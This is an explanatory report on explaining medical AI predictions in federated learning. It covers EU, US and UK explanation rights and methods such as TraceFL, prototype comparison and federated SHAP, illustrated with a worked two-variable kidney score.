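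It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect in December 2026. Before the omnibus, official advice such as the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. So on paper the right has applied since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. The phrase "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" can be read as a reference to the list alone, in which case a patient can already invoke the right against a triage system. It can also be read to mean that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so the right does not yet cover any system. The second reading looks stronger, because the postponed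 rules also contain the exceptions that take some listed systems out of the high-risk class. A patient who needs an answer now would do better to rely on data protection law.

Article 86 refers to the decision and to the system's role in it, so a hospital might satisfy it by stating that the triage software suggested low priority and that a nurse agreed because the patient's pulse and breathing were normal, without explaining how the software reached its suggestion. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. That would be hard without knowing which inputs counted. For example, a patient can't object to a mistyped creatinine of 11 if nobody tells her that creatinine influenced the result.

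### Data protection law and the ruling on credit scores

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, and a commentary at AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR's equivalent overshadows it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whoever controls the use of their data whether an automated decision has been made about them. If so, they can get meaningful information about the logic involved and the decision's significance and expected consequences for them. Article 22 defines the relevant decisions as those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only in limited cases, and if they use health data, the patient must usually have given explicit consent or a law must permit them for reasons of substantial public interest.

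The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

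The two-variable kidney score can illustrate such an answer. Suppose a hospital's software automatically orders extra monitoring for anyone who scores above 3.0. The 80-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1 scores 0.035 × 80 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 3.35. A 69-year-old with the same creatinine would have scored 2.97 and not been flagged. At 80, she would have avoided the flag only with a creatinine of 0.4 or lower, which is below the normal range. A doctor can tell her in one sentence that her age put her above the threshold. The GDPR right to this kind of explanation of a single prediction is in force, though a patient could easily mistake the explanation for medical advice.

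For most clinical models, the obstacle to applying Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply when a doctor looks at the score, examines the patient and then decides. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), where it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an alert that ward staff always act on and have no time to question. But the case was about lending, and a hospital would argue that its doctors exercise their own judgement.

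The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of an omnibus package. White & Case noted in summer 2026 that Parliament and Council were still negotiating them.

### The American exemption for decision support

American law approaches the question from the other side. Nobody owes the clinician an explanation as such, but a developer who provides one may avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says that decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

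1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the intention is not for her to rely primarily on the software.

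The fourth condition is about individual recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to describe the software's logic and the data behind it in plain language, report how they validated the software, and show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. Such guidance isn't binding, but developers plan around it.

Image models fail the first condition however good their heatmaps are, and a score may be regulated as a device even if its users can understand it. In 2022 the FDA considered that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. It also treated software that warns of an emergency such as sepsis as a device, because staff would have little time to review anything. By that standard the two-variable kidney score would have been a device, even though anyone can check its arithmetic. In January 2026 the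 FDA relaxed the third condition, and it will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers who want federal certification for their electronic health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's intended use, what data trained it, how it was validated and how the developer assessed its fairness. The facts describe the tool in general and don't explain an individual patient's score. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulation package. The proposal alone doesn't suspend them, but a hospital that relies on these facts should check whether the office has since made the removal final.

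### The United Kingdom

Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act, and its closest rule is in data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. They loosen the restrictions on automated decisions in general but keep tighter ones for health data. When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

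In 2024 the British regulator, the MHRA, published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles recommend explaining the logic of the system where possible, but they are voluntary. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### Six training hospitals and a seventh

Suppose six hospitals, two each in Austria, Belgium and Spain, train a kidney score by federated averaging. They release it after 2 August 2028, so the AI Act's duties apply in full, and a hospital in Ireland uses it.

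The provider is whoever develops the score, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If a hospital in Vienna runs the central server and releases the model as its own, it is the provider, and the other five hospitals don't become providers merely by training the model. A company or a consortium with its own legal identity could also be the provider. Device law lets a hospital make devices for its own patients under lighter rules, but not if it transfers them to another legal entity, such as the Irish hospital. The hospitals therefore need to choose an organisation to go through the device procedure as manufacturer.

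If all six share a file of weights and none takes formal responsibility for it, the Irish hospital could become the provider as well as the deployer by putting the model into service under its own name. The same could happen if it bought Vienna's model and substantially modified it, for instance by training it further on Irish patients' data. The omnibus now requires the first provider to cooperate in such a case by supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly from the start that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that hardly works for a kidney score, which is already high-risk.

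As the provider, Vienna must describe the training data, but it has seen only its own. Article 10 doesn't require any one person to look at all the records, so Vienna can assemble its description from what the other five hospitals report. It can probably use Article 25(4) to get these reports, since that article requires a written agreement between a provider and any third party that supplies a model, component or process for the system. The weights that each hospital sends back fit this wording fairly well, although its drafters were presumably thinking of software vendors. Under the omnibus, breaching Article 25(4) can lead to a fine.

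A sensible agreement would have each hospital report patient numbers, ages, missing values, error rates by patient group and, above all, how it defined the outcome. If all six reported that 12 per cent of their patients had kidney injury, the data would look consistent even if two had counted any rise in creatinine and the other four only patients who needed dialysis. Vienna could then formally comply and still describe the data wrongly, and because of federation opacity it could not discover the error by inspecting the data.

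The Irish hospital is the deployer. It receives the Article 13 instructions from Vienna and should compare its own patients with the description of the training data, because no Irish laboratories or patients contributed to that data. Its staff must be able to override the score.

A GDPR request from the patient also goes to the Irish hospital, not to Vienna, because the hospital decides how to use her data. If a doctor reviewed the score and made the decision herself, the patient has no EU right to the reasons behind it. She can still get a copy of the data the hospital holds about her, which would normally include the score, and any information her doctor must give her under Irish consent law. Her daughter would need her permission to ask on her behalf.

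If the software acted by itself, the hospital would have to explain how the software used her data to reach that result. For a two-variable score, the hospital could do this from the published weights, as in the calculation above. For a neural network, it would probably need Vienna's help, so it should secure that help in its contract before any patient asks for an explanation.

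## What joint training hides from every hospital

If the Irish hospital asks Vienna to explain a score, Vienna can send the weights but can't show all the patient data behind them, because it has seen only its own. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) calls this federation opacity, meaning that nobody with a stake in the model can access, analyse or curate the data that trained it. The paper distinguishes this from inference opacity, where users can't tell why a model gives a certain output for certain inputs.

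In their example, a federated model gives a patient a 73 per cent chance of developing breast cancer within five years. Her doctor can't tell her how it reached that figure. This problem, called inference opacity, affects any large neural network. If she asked whether the model had learned from women like her, no one at any of the hospitals could fully answer. This second problem is called federation opacity, and the two together make up the "double black box".

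A neural network trained on a single hospital's records has only inference opacity, while the two-variable kidney score has only federation opacity. Anyone can see that creatinine has a weight of 0.5 in the score, but nobody can look through all the records that made it 0.5 rather than 0.8. Choosing a readable model, as Rudin recommends, therefore removes inference opacity but leaves federation opacity.

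The peer-reviewed version, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2026), focuses on federation opacity. Its abstract emphasizes fairness between institutions, accountability, and poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training to damage the model.

### The argument about training cases

The 2025 paper's argument about explanations has four steps:

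1. One way to explain a prediction is to identify the training cases that did most to produce it. This is called training-data attribution.
2. Attribution requires access to the training cases.
3. Federated learning denies that access.
4. So nobody can explain a federated model's predictions in this way.

Hatherley and colleagues think some explanations are still possible under federation, including those based on input features, such as SHAP values, and studies of a network's internal workings.

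Attribution rests on the idea of influence. *Lazy But Effective* (2025), a paper on federated learning, defines the influence of a case $z_j$ on a data set $Z$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z_j, Z) = \min_\theta R(Z,\theta) - \min_\theta R(Z \cup \{z_j\},\theta)$$

where $R$ is the average error of a model with weights $\theta$. A positive value means that adding the case lowers the error. To explain one patient's score, you would compare the score with and without the case. A doctor might learn this way that a high score rests mainly on a few old records with the wrong diagnosis, which a SHAP value can't show.

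The third step is weaker than it looks. Hatherley and colleagues support it by saying that federated learning is meant to guarantee that nobody can infer anything about the training data from the finished model. But earlier in the same paper they describe attacks that do this, such as working out whether a given patient was in the training set. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* also warns that updates and outputs can leak information even though the records stay local. Federation prevents direct access to the records, which is weaker protection than the guarantee Hatherley and colleagues describe.

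The argument fits differential privacy better. This technique adds noise during training so that no single patient's record can change the model much. If it works as intended, no single record can explain much of a prediction either, regardless of who has access.

### Who loses sight of the data

The developer of an ordinary commercial model can usually inspect its training data, but the developer of a federated model can't, because the records stay at each hospital. Federation seems to change nothing about what the Irish hospital itself can see, since a hospital that buys a commercial model can't see the training data either.

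| | Pooled model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All the records | At most its own hospital's records |
| Hospital that helped train the model | Its own records | Its own records |
| Hospital that only uses the model | None | None |
| Auditor | Can ask the developer for everything | Has to ask each hospital |

The developer loses the most by not seeing the data, which also affects everyone who relies on the developer's checks. A developer who holds all the chest films can look through them and notice that those of the sickest patients are marked "portable". The developer of a federated model has to know what to look for and ask each hospital to check for it.

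Hatherley and colleagues give examples of what could go unnoticed. One hospital might leave the labelling to a first-year resident while another has several experienced doctors agree on each label. Dentistry alone uses more than 100 models of CT scanner, which differ in contrast, noise and sharpness. A developer can't correct the labels or add patients from a group that has too few.

Studies of federated models can provide some information about the training data. For example, hospitals can count their patients by age, sex and diagnosis and share only the counts. But these counts reveal only the problems somebody thought to count, and a total does not show whether the labels behind it are correct.

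### Working out influence inside each hospital

The second step of the argument conflates calculating a case's influence with looking at the case. Only looking at the case requires the record to leave the hospital.

Suppose a training step on case $z$ changes the weights $w$ by $-\eta \nabla L(z,w)$, where $L$ is the model's error on that case, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The score $f(x,w)$ of a new patient $x$ then changes by about

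$$-\eta\, \nabla f(x,w) \cdot \nabla L(z,w)$$

Adding this up over all of training gives an estimate of how much case $z$ raised or lowered the patient's score. TracIn, one of the methods that Hatherley and colleagues consider lost, works in roughly this way.

Each hospital already has most of what this calculation needs, because it holds its own cases and receives the current model from the server in every round. The Irish hospital would send the term for its patient, $\nabla f(x,w)$, for each saved version of the model. Each of the six training hospitals would then calculate the influence of its own cases and return a summary. Influences are additive, so the six totals can be added to give the overall figure without pooling the records.

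The summary could show that patients who had heart surgery in Graz accounted for much of the increase. A doctor in Graz could then check those records, but the Irish doctor still couldn't, so she would have to trust the check. The hospitals would also have to keep the model from every round and answer requests for years after training. A summary based on very few patients might also identify one of them.

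So federation makes this kind of explanation costly and splits it between hospitals, but it doesn't make it impossible.

### Tracing a prediction to a hospital

A simpler question is which hospital did most to produce a prediction. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, answer it on the central server, without any change to what the hospitals do. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result. For one prediction, the method goes through these steps:

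1. It runs the patient's data through the joint model and records what goes into and out of each neuron.
2. It measures how much the prediction would change if each neuron's output changed slightly.
3. It splits each neuron's weighted sum between the hospitals. This is possible because each weight in the joint model is an average of the hospitals' weights.
4. It multiplies each hospital's part by the neuron's importance from step 2, gives later layers more weight, and adds up the results for each hospital.

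For hospital $k$, with a share $p_k$ of the patients, the total is

$$T_k = p_k \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j \sum_i w_{k,j}^{i}\, z_j^{i}$$

where $c_j$ is the importance of neuron $j$, $\beta_j$ the extra weight for its layer, $z_j^{i}$ its inputs, and $w_{k,j}^{i}$ the weights that hospital $k$ sent for it.

The two-variable score is a single neuron, so the sum is short. The 80-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1 scored 3.35. Hospital A contributed 0.25 × (0.02 × 80 + 0.8 × 1.1) = 0.62, and hospital B contributed 0.75 × (0.04 × 80 + 0.4 × 1.1) = 2.73.

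| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the score that comes through its weights | 0.62 | 2.73 |
| What the score would be without this hospital | 3.64 | 2.48 |
| Effect of its taking part | −0.29 | +0.87 |

The rows measure different things. Hospital A supplied 0.62 of the score, but the score would have been higher without it. To find out whether the patient would have passed the threshold of 3.0 without hospital B, her family needs the second row, which TraceFL doesn't calculate. Calculating it for a neural network means training again without the hospital.

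Some researchers do measure a hospital's effect by leaving it out. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues describe work that uses Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, to give each site a share of the credit for the joint model, mostly so that the federation can reward sites fairly. A Shapley value averages a site's effect over every possible combination of the other sites, so an exact calculation for six hospitals would need models for all 63 combinations of hospitals.

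### How well the tracing works

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six data sets, including 107,180 images of colon tissue in nine classes and 58,830 abdominal CT images in eleven classes. They simulated the sites by dividing each data set unevenly. For predictions that the joint model got right, TraceFL identified the responsible site about 99 per cent of the time.

That figure depends on a generous definition of "responsible". Gill and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the top-ranked site had training data with the predicted label. This makes sense if only one hospital has images of a certain tissue. But all six hospitals training the kidney score have patients with and without kidney injury, so by this definition TraceFL would be right whichever hospital it named.

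Their other experiment is more convincing because they knew which site was at fault. They chose one of ten sites and changed a label throughout its data, for instance marking tissue from around a tumour as fat. They then compared how well TraceFL and FedDebug, their own earlier tool, identified the site that had caused the joint model's errors. FedDebug looks for the site whose model behaves least like the others.

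| Medical images | How the data differ between sites | FedDebug | TraceFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | Strongly | 0% | 100% |
| Abdominal CT | Less strongly | 44.4% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | Strongly | 0% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | Less strongly | 68.7% | 100% |

FedDebug probably fails when sites differ strongly because an honest hospital with unusual patients then looks like the faulty one. In medicine, a tool that flags outliers could mistake a specialist centre for a faulty site. TraceFL avoided that mistake here, but the test had one faulty site with a systematic labelling error. A hospital that gets 5 per cent of its labels wrong at random would be much harder to find.

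TraceFL also uses only the weights that the sites sent in one round, so a hospital that shaped the model for 50 rounds but missed the last one gets no share of the responsibility. It works only for classification, not for models that write text.

Finally, the server has to see each hospital's weights separately. Many federations would rather prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *FedAttr* (2026) offers a way round this for federated training of language models. The server asks for the sums of several groups that include the hospital in question and several that don't, and subtracts the average of the second from the average of the first:

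$$\widehat{\Delta}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of a group's updates, the groups $U_m$ include hospital $i$, and the groups $V_m$ don't. Suppose the groups with hospital A are {A, B} and {A, C}, and those without it are {B, D} and {C, E}. Subtracting the average sum of the second pair from that of the first cancels B and C, leaving A's update minus the average of D's and E's. So the server gets a rough estimate of A's update. The more accurate the estimate, the better the server can trace errors, and the less protection secure aggregation provides.

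### Comparing what hospitals have learned

TraceFL identifies a hospital to the server but doesn't show what is wrong with its data. *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning* (Naumova, Devos and colleagues, 2024) lets each hospital look for the problem using its own images. The method uses a network that learns prototypes, which are typical patterns for each diagnosis, such as the outline of an enlarged heart. The network classifies a new image by how closely parts of it match the prototypes.

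Each hospital first trains such a network alone, and then all of them train one together. Each hospital then marks the region of its own test images that best matches its local prototypes and the region that best matches the joint ones. A large difference between the two regions suggests that some hospital's data are biased. The hospitals exchange only model weights and prototypes, never images.

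Naumova and colleagues tried this by dividing a public set of chest X-rays evenly among four simulated sites. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for patients with and without the condition. Guessing would score 50 per cent. For detecting an enlarged heart, joint training reached 74.1 per cent, compared with 71.6 for sites training alone and 74.5 for a model trained on the pooled data.

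Then they biased one site. In one version, they put a small red emoji on all of its images of enlarged hearts. In the other, they replaced its images of fluid around the lungs with images showing chest drains, the tubes doctors use to remove the fluid. The second bias could easily occur in a real hospital.

| | Biased site's images | Other sites' images |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji: model trained by the biased site alone | 100% | 50% |
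| Emoji: joint model | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Drain: model trained by the biased site alone | 73.2% | 50.4% |
| Drain: joint model | 49.7% | 50.0% |

One biased site out of four made the joint model almost useless for everyone. In the emoji version, the biased site could see why, because its local prototypes matched the emoji while the joint ones matched the heart. With the drains, the joint prototypes also shifted, from the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects, to the upper part of the image.

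The emoji result also shows that judging a model by its prototypes alone can lead someone to approve a bad one. The joint prototypes still pointed to the heart, as a radiologist would want, although the model was barely better than guessing.

The method works best for the site that has the problem. The other three sites saw almost no difference between their local and joint prototypes, but the joint model did worse than their own. From that they would know that something was wrong in the federation, but not which site was causing it. If the biased site doesn't compare its prototypes, or doesn't report what it finds, the other sites can't identify it by comparing theirs.

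Dividing the data evenly also made the task easier, because any large difference had to come from the planted bias. Real hospitals have different scanners and patients, so their prototypes may differ for harmless reasons, and a radiologist would have to judge which differences matter.

### Who answers for a bad update

Hatherley and colleagues also consider what happens after harm occurs. Suppose one hospital's poor data teach the joint model a false association, and doctors elsewhere give patients the wrong treatment as a result. If nobody can trace the error, nobody can hold the hospital responsible, and other hospitals have less reason to be careful. The developers may also have to withdraw the model from every hospital while they redesign it.

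TraceFL weakens the claim that such errors are untraceable, at least when they are gross. But tracing an error doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) make this point about swarm learning in their commentary *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?* In swarm learning, hospitals exchange updates directly and take turns combining them, without a permanent central server. A shared, hard-to-alter ledger records who sent each update, when, and whether they followed the protocol. Although all but one of them work on a swarm learning project, Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger doesn't show whether the data behind an update were good, or determine who should investigate or who may exclude a hospital.

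They recommend agreeing on these matters before training starts, with each hospital checking its own data against shared standards for labelling, representativeness and who to include. They add that federations may have an advantage here, since the people who collected the data stay involved and know its weaknesses. That is plausible, but it depends on hospitals giving the work some priority. In *Ethics In Federated Learning*, Jones and Barbereau (2026) reviewed 27 papers, interviewed seven practitioners and found that privacy got most of the attention, while accountability, fairness and transparency got much less.

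The standards have to be specific. If the six hospitals with the kidney score defined kidney injury differently, a ledger would still record six updates as on time and correctly formatted. The hospitals would find the mismatch only by comparing their written definitions.

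## How an explanation is computed across hospitals

Two hospitals that run the same model can explain the same patient's score differently. This happens with SHAP values because they are computed by comparing the patient with a set of reference patients, called the background data, and each hospital has data only on its own patients. A federation therefore has to agree on how to produce explanations as well as how to train the model.

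### From a cooperative game to a kidney score

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who win something together should divide it. Each player gets the average amount they add by joining, taken over all the groups of other players that could have formed beforehand. Lundberg and Lee applied the idea to prediction models in 2017 and called the method SHAP. *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, summarises SHAP as treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

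*DPVS-Shapley* (2024) gives the formula for sites that share the credit for a joint model. Written for inputs, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $S$ is a group of inputs that excludes input $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ keep the patient's values and the others take the values of the background patients. The fractions give every group size equal weight.

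The two-variable kidney score has only two inputs, so age can join either an empty group or creatinine:

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{age}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{age, creatinine}) - v(\text{creatinine})\big]$$

In a weighted sum, swapping the background ages for the patient's own age changes the average score by the same amount whatever the creatinine is. Both brackets are therefore equal, and the formula shrinks to

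$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

An input's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value $x_i$ and the background average $\bar{x}_i$.

Suppose a 70-year-old patient has a creatinine of 2.0. The joint weights, 0.035 for age and 0.5 for creatinine, give her a score of 3.45. Suppose also that hospital A's patients are on average 50 years old with a creatinine of 1.0, and hospital B's are 75 with a creatinine of 1.8.

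| Background patients | Average age | Average creatinine | Average score | Share of age | Share of creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 1.0 | 2.25 | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Hospital B | 75 | 1.8 | 3.525 | −0.175 | +0.10 |
| Both together | 68.75 | 1.6 | 3.21 | +0.04 | +0.20 |

The two shares in each row add up to the gap between her score and the average score. At hospital A, age is the main reason for her high score, because she is 20 years older than the average patient there. At hospital B, age lowers her score, because she is five years younger than average. If A transfers her to B, her notes could contain both explanations, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

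All three rows are correct, but they describe different comparisons. A doctor at B who tells the family that the patient's age lowers her risk will mislead them, because the model's risk score rises with every extra year of age. The doctor could accurately say, "Her age adds less than it does for most of our patients." Any display of SHAP values should state whom the patient is being compared with.

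The short formula no longer works for a neural network, because the effect of age may depend on creatinine. The full formula requires $v(S)$ for every group of inputs, and 20 inputs form 1,048,576 groups. The model has to run once per background patient for each group. KernelSHAP, a common version of the method, saves time by using only a sample of the groups. A small background also saves time, but it has to represent the patients well.

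### A shared summary of the patients

A developer with pooled data normally uses the training set, or a sample of it, as the background. In a federation, those records are spread across the hospitals. Even a sample of 50 records would contain real patients' data, and everyone who wanted to explain a prediction would need a copy.

In *Federated SHAP*, Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues tested what happens when each site uses its own records to explain a prediction. They divided a set of speech recordings unevenly among ten simulated sites and had every site explain the same prediction of the same model. For two of the five inputs, some sites reported a positive share and others a negative one, as hospitals A and B do for age.

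Their solution is to build one artificial background that every site can use. For tables of data, the sites do this by clustering:

1. The server sends out 50 provisional centres, each a made-up record.
2. Each site works out how closely its own records match each centre, and returns only totals.
3. The server uses the totals to move the centres, and the steps repeat until the centres stop moving.

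The 50 centres then serve as the background. Ducange and colleagues tried this on six non-medical data sets and compared the SHAP values with those from a background of all the pooled training data. In one trial on the speech data, the total discrepancy was 2.23 with the centres as background and 4.31 with randomly generated records. Even for the test case where the clustered background did worst, the most important input was correctly identified and the shares broadly had the right signs.

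They also tried adding random noise to every record and sharing the noisy records. Strong noise often gave worse explanations than random records did. Weak noise gave explanations about as good as clustering, but it hid the original records less well and required a background as large as the training set.

A federation that uses cluster centres should also record how many patients each centre represents. Suppose the clustering in the kidney example produced one centre for each hospital, at that hospital's averages. If both centres count equally, the average background age is 62.5 and the share of age is +0.26. If B's centre counts three times as much as A's, because B has three times as many patients, the share returns to +0.04. With 50 centres the error from equal weighting would probably be smaller, but it could still matter for a hospital with unusual patients.

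Clustering doesn't work for images, because the average of many scans is a blur. Ducange and colleagues instead had the sites jointly train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, a background of artificial images gave SHAP values closer to the pooled ones than a background of random noise did. Explaining one digit took 7 seconds with 6,000 artificial images and 75 seconds with all 60,000 real ones. Increasing the number of artificial images to 60,000 barely improved the explanations.

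The artificial digits caused one false signal in the explanations, a faint frame around the edge of the picture that was absent when the background consisted of real digits. On a chest X-ray, a frame like that could suggest that the model was reading markings at the edge, such as the word "portable". A radiologist might then reject a sound model, or might learn to ignore the edge and miss a model that does read the markings.

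A common background guarantees that every hospital gets the same explanation for the same patient, even a hospital that only uses the model, such as the Irish one. But a doctor at hospital A who is deciding which of her own patients to see first may be better served by comparing them with hospital A's averages than with those of the whole federation.

### Averaging the hospitals' explanations

The alternative is to leave the background data in the hospitals and combine the explanations. The server sends the patient's values to every site, each site computes SHAP values against its own records, and the server averages them. *Explaining Black-Boxes in Federated Learning* (Corbucci, Guidotti and Monreale, 2023) proposed this method for horizontal federation and reported encouraging preliminary results on two data sets.

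If the server weights each hospital's explanation by the hospital's number of patients, the average matches the pooled explanation. For the 70-year-old, age's share becomes 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × (−0.175) = +0.04, and creatinine's becomes 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = +0.20. Weighting the hospitals equally would give +0.26 and +0.30. The match also holds for neural networks, because each $v(S)$ is an average over background patients, and the average over all patients equals the patient-weighted average of the hospitals' averages. It is exact only if each hospital uses all its records and computes $v(S)$ for every group of inputs.

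In *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further and compared eight ways of combining explanations. One gives sites equal votes, the others favour or select sites where the model predicts well or the explanation seems more faithful, and none weights sites by patient numbers.

The faithfulness test replaces one input at a time with the site's average and records the model's confidence in its original answer. An explanation scores well if the inputs it gives the largest shares are the ones whose replacement lowers that confidence most. The best method overall kept only the quarter of sites with the most faithful explanations for each case. In a test with 12 simulated sites that classified dry beans, it ranked first of 11 methods. An explainer with access to the pooled data ranked last when the sites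 had similar data and third when the data were very uneven.

Bonsignori and colleagues attribute this to local expertise. A site whose records resemble the case may explain it better than a background that mixes patients from all sites. That could be true in medicine, where a trauma centre's patients are a more natural comparison for a crash victim than a general hospital's.

But the test favours the winning method, because it selects and judges explanations with the same measure. For the beans, faithfulness was also negative on average for every method, so the winner's score was only the least negative. Each site also measures faithfulness against its own averages. In the kidney example, replacing the patient's age with A's average of 50 lowers her score by 0.70, and replacing it with B's average of 75 raises the score by 0.175. These changes exactly match the shares that A and B give to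 age. Both hospitals would therefore get perfect faithfulness scores for explanations that contradict each other, so the federation can't use this measure to choose between them.

On a simpler task, predicting who earns a high income, the shared cluster centres did as well as the best combination method. In the tests with 50 or more sites, several combination methods performed about equally.

Averaging has practical drawbacks too. Every request sends a patient's values to all the hospitals and depends on all their servers responding. In *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability* (2025), the same group avoided these problems by having the hospitals jointly train a second network that estimates the SHAP values directly. They added noise during training to protect the records, and studied how the amount of noise affected the quality of the explanations.

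Averages also hide disagreement between hospitals. The combined share of +0.04 suggests that age hardly matters for the 70-year-old, although it matters a good deal when she is compared with A's patients. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues report a similar loss in a study of cyberattacks. When the server combined what each site's model attended to in its system logs, the result was more general but diluted patterns specific to single sites. They note that hospitals similarly differ in their patients' diseases.

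A federation could show a doctor the local explanation beside the common one. The intrusion detection system in XAI FL-IDS does something similar. It stores the explanations from each site and those for the joint model, so researchers can watch how they change during training. But its server computes the joint explanations on a central test set, and hospitals that keep all their records local would not have one.

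Combining explanations gives a dishonest site another way to do harm. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), the sites add noise to summaries of their explanations and combine them into one common reference, and the server sees only the total. The paper's list of possible attacks includes submitting false summaries. An honest error could enter the same way, for example if one hospital recorded creatinine in different units from the others.

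### Why heatmaps need no reference patients

Grad-CAM, the usual method for heatmaps, needs only the image and the model. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters that each respond to some pattern. The last of these layers still keeps a rough map of where in the image each filter responded. Tunduny and Shibwabo describe Grad-CAM as an explainer that uses this remaining spatial information. It has three steps:

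1. Run the image through the network and keep the map $A^k$ of each filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer.
2. Measure how much the score $y$ for the diagnosis would rise if the filter's response rose slightly, averaged over all $Z$ patches of the map. This gives the filter's weight $\alpha_k$.
3. For each patch, add up the filters' responses multiplied by their weights, and set negative totals to zero.

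In symbols, the value at the patch in row $u$ and column $v$ is

$$L_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Suppose a network for chest X-rays has two filters, with weights of 0.6 and −0.2 for pneumonia. In a patch of the lower left lung they respond with 5 and 1, so the patch gets 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8 and shows up brightly on the heatmap. In a patch near the shoulder they respond with 1 and 4, so the total is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, which is set to zero.

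A Grad-CAM heatmap leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, and it is also coarse. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the widely used network ResNet-50 ends with a map of 16 by 16 patches, which the software stretches to cover the image. The edge of a coloured region therefore doesn't mark the edge of a lesion.

The calculation uses no data from other patients, so any hospital with the joint model can do it alone, and two hospitals will get the same heatmap for the same image. If each hospital adapts its copy of the model to its own scanners, their heatmaps may differ.

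### When each site holds different inputs

In vertical federation, a hospital might hold the patients' ages and a laboratory their creatinine values. If the model is a weighted sum, this split is easy to handle. The hospital knows the weight for age, the patient's age and the average age, so it can calculate age's contribution to the prediction on its own. The laboratory can do the same for creatinine.

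A neural network is harder to explain because the groups of inputs in the Shapley formula mix both parties' data. To find the effect of age when creatinine takes a background value, the hospital must supply the age and the laboratory the background creatinine value. Both must use the same background patient each time. With 20 inputs and 50 background patients, the full calculation would take over 52 million joint runs of the network. Sampling reduces the number, but each run still requires an exchange between the two parties.

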